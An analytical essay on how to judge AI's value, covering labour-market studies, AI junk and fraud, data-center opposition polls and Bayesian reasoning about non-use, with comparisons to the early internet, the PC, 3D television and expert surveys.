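AI may be the reason a graduate never gets an interview, whether or not she uses it. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, has fallen behind that of their peers. But in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied.

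These findings are compatible. The Danish study covered workers of all ages, and a company can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours. A gap between two groups also doesn't show that jobs have disappeared overall. Suppose a city has 100 young programmers and 100 young care workers. If the number of programmers falls to 90 and the number of care workers rises to 110, there are 18 percent fewer programmers than care workers, but 200 young people still have jobs.

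AI may not be responsible for the whole gap either, since software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Even if AI is responsible, others gain part of what young workers lose. A company that saves a $50,000 salary makes more profit or charges its customers less. That doesn't help the graduate who spent four years learning to program, but it is part of AI's total effect.

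Most workers don't seem to expect to be among the losers. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, but only 30 percent of those in work told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned it might make their own job obsolete. These answers could be consistent, because respondents may be thinking of job losses among people who haven't started work yet.

### Junk and fraud

AI makes it easy to produce text that someone else has to read. Baumann and Akçay note that AI-generated content is now common on Wikipedia, in news articles and in scientific papers. Some of it is good, and the burden on readers depends on how hard it is to tell the good text from the bad.

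AI has both burdened and helped the volunteers behind curl, a free program that transfers data in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security warnings people had sent the project that year were AI-generated junk. Each one took its sender a few minutes, but the volunteers needed much longer to rule it out. Later that year, a security researcher used AI tools to find dozens of real flaws in curl. The volunteers fixed them, which benefits even people who have never heard of the program.

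Measures of private value also count gains from fraud. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write convincing messages from a fake bank and makes $2,000 a month. He would refuse $500 to give up the chatbot, so a survey like Brynjolfsson's would count him among the users who value AI most. But his gain is his victims' loss, and honest people also have to spend time and money protecting themselves. Society is therefore worse off, even though the survey records a benefit of at least $500. Banks can also use AI to detect fraud, and their customers benefit without knowing it.

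### Storm forecasts and research

AI has also made hurricane forecasts more accurate. Suppose a better forecast shows that a storm will miss a county, so 10,000 households there avoid an evacuation that would have cost them $500 each. Together they save $5 million, even if none of them has used AI or approves of it.

That $5 million doesn't count in favour of chatbots, because the models that forecast storms are a different technology. They learn from weather records, do a different job and take far less computing power to run. A country could have better forecasts without building data centers for chatbots. People who weigh the benefits of "AI" against its drawbacks are often comparing the benefits of one technology with the drawbacks of another.

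Research is harder to separate in this way, because scientists use the same chatbots as everyone else. A patient can benefit from a drug that a chemist found with Claude's help, even if the patient thinks chatbots are useless. AI's contribution depends on what would have happened without it. If a treatment worth $100 million a year to patients would have arrived two years later anyway, AI has added about $200 million, not the full value of the treatment.

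Patients also gain nothing until someone has tested the idea and turned it into something they can use. Four in ten scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so some of the time AI saves them hasn't benefited anyone else yet.

### How little innovators keep

Companies that create a new technology usually keep only a small part of what it is worth. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports his estimate that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation. They kept around 7 percent at first, and their share shrank over time. For every dollar that innovators kept, other people therefore gained about $44:

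$$\frac{100 - 2.2}{2.2} \approx 44$$

Most of that went to customers, mainly through lower prices, so Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show how much reached people who never bought the product. But as a technology spreads, it becomes harder to separate users from non-users. Someone who has never used a chatbot may pay less for a translated manual because the translator used one.

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the benefits is a reason not to judge AI's value by the profits of the companies that make it. It doesn't show that AI is worth 45 times those profits, because it is an average over half a century of very different inventions, and some innovators kept a far larger or smaller share. The calculation also wouldn't work for OpenAI, which is losing money. Nordhaus measured the returns from successful innovation without subtracting the harm that new products did to bystanders,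 and a company that keeps 2 percent of the benefits may also bear only a small part of that harm.

### Who should have a say

In January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that AI companies need the consent of people outside the industry. *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he was speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026), Nadella said the industry would quickly lose "even the social permission to take something like energy" unless it used AI to improve people's lives. He called energy a scarce resource, which is why other people have a claim on how companies use it.

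Much of the public already seems reluctant to give that permission locally. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent opposed a data center in their area in March, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in early spring to 61 percent in early summer. It also notes that New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centers. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home in October, up from 28 percent in January.

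These polls don't show whether AI is useful, because people can oppose a data center and still value AI, just as they can object to a nearby nuclear plant and still value electricity. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their views in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned their local quality of life. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points in four months while views of AI in general barely changed, and how much people used AI at the start didn't predict whether they opposed data centers later.

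Many people also know little about data centers. A quarter of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in January that they had heard nothing about them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that most Americans don't feel they know a lot about data centers, and that this adds to their unease. Supporters can be mistaken too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent of supporters gave job creation as a reason for their support, although data centers employ few people once built.

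But a person doesn't need to be right about AI's value to have a claim to be heard. Someone who lives beside a data center is well placed to judge whether the noise keeps her awake, although she is a poor judge of whether the center will help to cure a disease. She would also have to live with the noise if the decision went against her. A court hears from the owner of a house before the government demolishes it for a railway, without first testing whether he understands the economics of rail travel. The hearing doesn't give him a veto, because the people who would gain from the railway also have a claim, but it lets him ask for compensation, as the non-users in the inland village could.

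Deciding whom to ask is harder. Sherman points out that residents who block a local data center won't protect themselves from higher bills, because grid operators spread the costs across whole regions. A town can therefore decide how much noise to accept, but only a state or regional authority can do much about electricity prices.

The interests of the two groups can also conflict. In the Texas model, letting companies build gas plants beside the data centers would cut the extra cost to a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month from $16.40 to $9.20. Companies would build them at 44 of the 51 places where data centers connect to the grid. Households across the state would save money, but some would have a gas plant built near them. A statewide poll could show a large majority in favor without showing what people near the plants think.

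## When is low use or low perceived usefulness evidence of low value?

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when that hypothesis is true than when its rival is true. A wet pavement is good evidence of overnight rain in most towns, but poor evidence in a town where a truck hoses down the streets every morning. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying a person's old odds by this ratio gives her new odds:

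$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A person might think AI is as likely to have low value as high value, which makes her odds 1 to 1, and then read that at least half of adults don't use AI tools. She guesses that the probability of so much non-use is 0.7 if AI's value is low and 0.5 if it is high. Dividing 0.7 by 0.5 gives 1.4, so her odds of low value become 1.4 to 1. The probability she gives to low value rises from 50 percent to only 58 percent (1.4 ÷ 2.4).

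If she had learned instead that most informed regular users were giving AI up, she might have guessed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The ratio of 6 would raise her belief in low value to 86 percent.

| Observation | Probability if value is low | Probability if value is high | Likelihood ratio | Belief in low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of adults don't use AI | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
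| Most informed regular users give it up | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| Most informed regular users keep it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate what makes evidence strong. If AI had low value, widespread non-use would be slightly more probable than widespread quitting (0.7 against 0.6), yet quitting is much stronger evidence of low value because a valuable product would rarely lose most of its experienced users. It could easily have many non-users, since some people haven't heard of it, some object to it on principle, and some have no work that suits it. The last row follows from the second because, if widespread quitting would be strong evidence of low value, its absence must be evidence against low value.

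The 0.5 also depends on what "high value" means. A small group of users accounts for much of AI's estimated value, so the total could be large even if most people had no use for it. Widespread non-use is much stronger evidence against high value to the typical adult than against high total value.

How much someone should believe that AI has low value also depends on their starting estimate. Someone who initially saw only a 20 percent chance that AI had low value would raise that to 26 percent on learning about the non-users, and to 60 percent on learning about the quitters.

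### What makes public doubt strong evidence

Restaurants are close to the ideal case for treating low use as evidence of low value. If 80 of 100 local people ate at a new restaurant last month and never went back, the food is probably bad. They tried the current menu, judged it by their own taste, and stopped after trying it, and the benefit of a restaurant comes mainly from eating there. By contrast, hardly anyone visits a sewage works, but that isn't evidence about its value to the town, because people benefit from it without visiting.

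AI tools meet these conditions only in part. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, but Gottfried and colleagues don't separate those who quit from those who never tried one. Weinberg argues that a meaningful share of the population has tried "the current state of AI" and decided to limit its use. In the Searchlight survey he cites, 29 percent of people had used AI tools but did so once a month or less. That is the right group to examine, but it can include someone who asked ChatGPT one question in 2023. People may also use AI rarely because they rarely need it, not because they have decided to limit their use.

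Some non-users seem open to AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025, 73 percent of adults said they would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. Eight months later, 49 percent used chatbots. Even if every chatbot user was among the willing, about a quarter of adults were willing to accept help from AI but didn't use a chatbot. However, only 13 percent of adults would let AI assist them "a lot".

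The condition that benefits come through personal use holds for AI's private value but not for its social value.

Independence matters because separate judgments multiply. If ten people each try a chatbot and dislike it, and each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the combined ratio is

$$1.4^{10} \approx 29$$

and a belief that started at 50 percent rises to 97 percent. If nine of the ten are repeating what the first one told them, the ratio is still 1.4.

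A small survey suggests that people pick up some objections to AI from others and form some on their own. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) describes the survey, in which the chatbot company Inflection AI questioned about 100 American adults who hadn't used a chatbot in the past week. When asked to explain why in their own words, most said they had no use for one. They then saw a list of 25 possible reasons and ticked 6.2 on average. Environmental impact was the most popular, chosen by 62 percent, though barely 7 percent had mentioned it unprompted. Kaye thinks that people who cite the environment are expressing a vaguer distrust of AI companies. The list may also have reminded people of a concern they really held. In either case, a complaint that people recognise from a list is more likely to have come from others than "I did not need it", which describes their own week.

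Films may also have influenced many people at once. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told Rob Wiblin on his podcast that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### How many people try AI and stop

Information systems researchers distinguish discontinuance, which means giving up a technology, from never adopting it. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English (AI-IDLE)* (2026) explains that people who quit have direct experience to compare with their expectations. Good data on how many people have quit AI are hard to find. Pew changed its question between 2024 and 2026, so its figures can't show how many stopped using AI.

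Comparing surveys gives a rough estimate of how many people tried chatbots and stopped using them. Searchlight found that 58 percent had tried tools like ChatGPT or Claude, and Pew found that 49 percent use chatbots. The 9-point gap would mean that about one in six people who had tried a chatbot no longer used one. The share would be nearly three in ten if we instead used Quinnipiac's finding that about 69 percent had ever used AI tools, but Quinnipiac asked about a wider range of products. Differences in samples and wording could easily account for much of either gap.

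One survey does suggest that people are using AI less. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports on a questionnaire that its parent company, Future, gave to 1,008 people. Thirty percent didn't use chatbots at all. TechRadar calls this a 24 percent jump in a year, which presumably means the figure rose from about 24 percent. The share using chatbots several times a day fell from about 20 percent to 14 percent.

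TechRadar doesn't explain how Future found these people, but it reports that readers of Future's publications were about twice as likely as everyone else to use AI daily. Since the overall rate was 31 percent, readers must have made up roughly half of the sample. If they made up more of it the year before, the reported rate of daily use could have fallen without anyone quitting.

In SSRS's polling, by contrast, weekly use rose by 13 percentage points between February and May 2026, according to PPC Land. But some people may still have stopped using AI, because a survey of this kind measures only the difference between the number who start and the number who stop. A rise of 13 points could mean that 13 percent of adults started and nobody stopped, or that 23 percent started and 10 percent stopped.

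OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. That would be evidence against widespread quitting if OpenAI had followed everyone who ever signed up. But an average that covers only active users can rise because people quit. If five people send two messages a week and five send ten, the average is six. When the five light users quit, the average rises to ten.

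People who go a week without using AI haven't necessarily quit. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 39.6 percent of working-age adults said they used generative AI in late 2024. That includes 7.3 percent of adults, or nearly a fifth of users, who said they hadn't used it in the previous week. Some of them may have stopped for good, while others may just have had nothing to ask.

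### Half of the internet's early users quit

The early internet is a warning against reading too much into quitting. Katz, Rice and Aspden (2001), in *The Internet, 1995-2000*, report a series of national telephone surveys that asked about former use as well as current use:

| Survey | Current users | Former users | Never used | Share of people who had tried it and stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
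| October 1995 | 8% | 8% | 84% | 50% |
| November 1996 | 19% | 11% | 70% | 37% |
| November 1997 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| March 2000 | 65% | 11.5% | 23.4% | 15% |

In 1995, the number of Americans who had given up the internet was as large as the number using it. Anyone who applied the likelihood ratio of 6 to that fact would have been 86 percent confident that the internet had little value.

It would have been a mistake to treat these people as informed regular users who had chosen to stop. Former users were more likely than current users to have learned to use the internet from friends and less likely to have learned at work, so many had probably only dabbled. Across the first three surveys, 23 percent of former users stopped because they lost access, usually by leaving a job or college, and 16 percent stopped because of the bills. Only 12 percent said the internet wasn't interesting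 enough. *Who's Not Online*, a Pew report (Lenhart, 2000), similarly found that 21 percent of those who had dropped out no longer had a computer, and 9 percent hadn't found the internet very interesting or useful.

Lost access is a much less likely reason for quitting ChatGPT than it was for quitting the internet in 1995, because ChatGPT is free and runs on phones people already own. So if half of the people who tried chatbots had stopped, that would be stronger evidence against AI's value than the 1995 figures were against the internet's. The rough estimates above suggest that far fewer have stopped.

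### People who saw no need to go online

Many Americans remained uninterested in the internet long after it became popular. In 2000, Pew found that half of American adults had no internet access, though Katz and colleagues counted more users that spring, so estimates depended on definitions then too. Of those without access in Pew's survey, 57 percent said they definitely or probably wouldn't get it, and 51 percent didn't think they were missing anything. In Pew's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003), 56 percent of non-users still said they would probably or definitely never go online.

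Similarly, 67 percent of people who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, though that is a much weaker refusal than "never".

Lenhart predicted from non-users' lack of interest that the internet's rapid growth would slow, and it did. Bick and colleagues show that adoption rose from 20 to 60 percent in the five years to 2002, then took about two more decades to reach 90 percent. So non-users' answers helped predict how fast the internet would spread, even though they would have been a poor guide to its value.

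In 2000 the doubters made up about 28 percent of adults (57 percent of half), and two decades later only about 10 percent of Americans were offline. But many of the doubters were old, and some of the change must have happened because they died and younger people took their place, so these figures don't show how many changed their minds. Some may have been right that they personally had no need for the internet.

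Yam sees a difference between the internet and AI. Roughly 40 percent of people used the internet in 1999, and in a Pew poll that year 62 percent liked having access to so much information. She says there was no comparable "hand wringing" about what the internet would do to society. She also points out that people chose to go online, whereas they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. But 54 percent of people who were offline in 2000 told Pew that the internet was dangerous, so the contrast is weaker among non-users.

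### Faster than the PC, and much cheaper

Bick and colleagues compare AI with earlier technologies by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product. They count from 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM released its PC, from 1995 for the internet and from 2022 for generative AI. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, AI reached nearly 40 percent of working-age adults in two years. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level, and the PC about 12.

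The starting dates are debatable. Bick and colleagues note that they chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. They also note that three popular computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make the PC's rise look even slower.

Almost all of AI's lead over the PC in adoption came from use outside work. At work, 25 percent of workers used a computer in 1984 and about 27 percent used generative AI in 2024. Outside work, 5 percent used a computer and 34 percent used generative AI. A home computer was expensive in 1984, while ChatGPT was free to try. For this reason, Bick and colleagues warn that similar adoption rates at work don't imply similar benefits.

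The comparison with the PC is more useful against the argument from low use. In 1984, three quarters of American workers didn't use a computer at work. That was poor evidence of what computers would eventually be worth, though it may have been decent evidence of what they were worth to most workers at the time. So the PC's history doesn't refute a skeptic who says only that AI isn't worth much to most people now.

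It is also unclear how much value the successful examples had. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, argues that people who compare AI with electricity, whose benefits took decades to appear, should give equal weight to other episodes. One is the productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s, which he thinks faded disappointingly early.

### When the doubters were right about 3D television

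Weak demand sometimes predicts failure. In the summer of 2010, the research company Nielsen showed 425 people a 30-minute reel of sports, concerts, films and other programmes in 3D. Gizmodo's *Study* reports that the share who were "very likely" to buy a 3D television in the next year fell from 25 percent before the viewing to 12 percent afterwards, while the share who were "not at all likely" rose from 13 to 30 percent.

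The 3DTV study comes close to meeting all four conditions. People tried the current product, nearly all of its benefit would have gone to the viewer, they answered for themselves, and many lost interest after trying it. Next TV's *3DTV Tickles Interest But Most Consumers Aren't Sold Yet* notes that a cable industry marketing association paid for the study, so the result is unlikely to reflect researchers' hostility to the product.

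But the participants also learned more about prices, and 68 percent of those who weren't interested cited the cost of the set. The glasses were another common objection. Yet according to ABC7 Chicago's *Study* (2010), 52 percent said that 3D was better than they had expected. People can enjoy a product and still decide that it isn't worth the money and bother.

People who doubted 3D television were right about the market. The Conversation reports that 3D sets fell from 23 percent of American television purchases to 8 percent in 2016. *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead* reports that LG and Sony, the last major manufacturers to offer the feature, dropped it from their 2017 models.

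### Survivorship bias

Past technologies can be used to support either side of the argument about AI: enthusiasts can cite the internet, and skeptics can cite 3D television. Enthusiasts can find examples more easily because people remember the products that survived early doubts and forget most of those that didn't. Drawing conclusions only from the products that survived is called survivorship bias.

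Consider 200 imaginary inventions:

| First reaction | Became valuable | Faded away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people shrugged | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Most people wanted it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Twenty years later, a writer lists inventions that people at first thought had little use. She remembers nine of the ten that became valuable, because she uses them every day, but only three of the 90 that faded away. The doubters were wrong about nine of the 12 inventions on her list, but only ten of the full 100.

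We can also calculate the likelihood ratio from the full record. People shrugged at 90 of the 150 inventions that faded (0.6) and at 10 of the 50 that became valuable (0.2), so the ratio for a shrug is 0.6/0.2, or 3. The writer couldn't calculate this from her list even if it were complete, because she would also need the inventions that people wanted immediately.

Early doubt was wrong about the internet and right about 3D television, but two famous cases can't show how often such doubt is right. To find that out, a historian would have to sample products by how people reacted at launch, regardless of how the products turned out, and then follow all of them.

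### The skeptics' best case

Non-use is more informative for AI than it was for the PC or the internet. ChatGPT has been mostly free since its release, and anyone with a phone or a computer can try it. Technology companies have also promoted AI heavily and added it to other products, so nearly everyone has had plenty of chances to find out whether it is useful to them. A skeptic could reasonably argue that if AI were very useful to nearly everyone, the probability of at least half of adults not using it would be 0.2, not 0.5. That would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.4 to 3.5, and belief in low value from 58 to 78 percent.

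But some people don't know how to use a chatbot, and others formed their impressions on older versions. Indifference has also been shrinking, since far more Americans use chatbots than did in 2024. These are all reasons to raise the 0.2, though probably not all the way back to 0.5.

Skeptics have their strongest case against the claim that AI already improves most people's lives. Just under half of adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots, so even if chatbots had improved every user's life, most adults would not have benefited directly. With SSRS's higher figure of 65 percent for weekly use, more than three quarters of users would need to be better off for the claim to hold. Only 30 percent of adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and the typical user would give up AI for a month for about $11. Defenders of the claim could point to benefits that reach people in other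 ways, but they would need evidence of those benefits.

Indifference is much weaker evidence about what AI will be worth in ten years or what it does for medical research. The public doesn't seem to think AI is trivial. Yam told Wiblin that 21 percent of Americans thought people were exaggerating how big a deal AI is, while 36 percent thought people were understating it.

### The same test for wide use

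Wide use of AI is also weak evidence of high value, given the numbers from the start of this section. This is true even though, according to the Harvard Gazette, the speed at which the public adopts a technology is widely thought to predict its economic impact. If the probability that at least half of adults don't use AI is 0.7 when its value is low and 0.5 when it is high, then the probability that most adults use it is 0.3 when its value is low and 0.5 when it is high. The likelihood ratio in favour of high value is therefore about 1.7, so learning that most adults use AI raises the probability of high value from 50 to 63 percent.

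Enthusiasts and skeptics also can't both count the same survey as support. The finding that half of adults use chatbots can either raise or lower a person's odds that AI is valuable, but not both. The direction depends on whether she would have expected more use than that from a valuable product that was free and just over three years old.

Wide use is strong evidence of value only under conditions much like those that make low use evidence of low value. People have to choose the product themselves, give up something for it, decide without pressure from others and keep using it. Nearly everyone at a conference will take a free pen, but this shows only that a pen is worth the effort of picking it up. Use by paying customers is better evidence if they are spending their own money.

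Sales figures can also overstate how much people value a feature, as they did with 3D television. At the technology's peak, nearly a quarter of the televisions Americans bought could show 3D. But LG, in a statement quoted by ProPakistani, said that 3D wasn't a top consideration for buyers and that anecdotal evidence suggested few people used it. Many buyers apparently wanted a good television and got 3D with it. Figures for AI use that include search summaries or an assistant inside WhatsApp can likewise count people who only wanted to search or send messages.

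Continued use by informed people is stronger evidence than a high adoption rate, but weaker than quitting. In the first table, continued use by such people favours high value by a ratio of 2.25 (0.9 divided by 0.4), while quitting favours low value by a ratio of 6. Habit, a manager's orders or the fear of falling behind can keep people using a product that does little for them. The circumstances that would make them abandon a product that does a lot for them are less common.

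### What the experts think

If most of the public lacks the experience to judge AI, experts might seem a better guide. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024:

| | Experts | Public |
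|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Have used a chatbot | 98% | 33% |
| Found chatbots extremely or very helpful (users only) | 61% | 33% |

The experts have used the tools far more than most people, and many understand why the models fail and how quickly they have improved. This knowledge can make them more pessimistic as well as more optimistic. Sixty-two percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

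But a person who knows how to train a language model doesn't necessarily know how useful it is to a plumber or a primary school. The experts' own experience may mislead them, since they do a lot of programming and writing, which suit chatbots well. Seventy-nine percent of them also thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while only 27 percent of Americans said they did. The experts may be partly right, because people often don't notice embedded AI. But an expert who overestimates how much others rely on chatbots will probably overestimate how much others benefit from them.

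The experts have interests at stake too. They earn their living from AI, and many presumably chose the field because they already thought it would do good. Seventy-six percent expected to benefit personally, and they may well be right even if most other people don't benefit.

Where experts work seems to affect their views. Thirty-nine percent of those at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60 percent of those at universities. Company staff may be more confident because they have a stake in their employers' reputation or because they see more of what the companies do. University researchers have a stake in AI too, since their grants and careers depend on interest in it.

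Knowledge can't explain all of the experts' optimism, because experts disagree widely among themselves. Sixty-three percent of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the female experts. If the sample had contained equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, which is still almost three times the public's figure. The survey also represents only the experts who chose to answer, and those excited about AI may have been more likely to respond.

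People who work on AI would probably be optimistic about it whether or not it was going to do much good, so their optimism is only weak evidence that it will. Their doubts are more informative because they run against their interests. Seventy percent of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66 percent of the public. Only about one in ten experts thought AI would be good for elections, and 56 percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.
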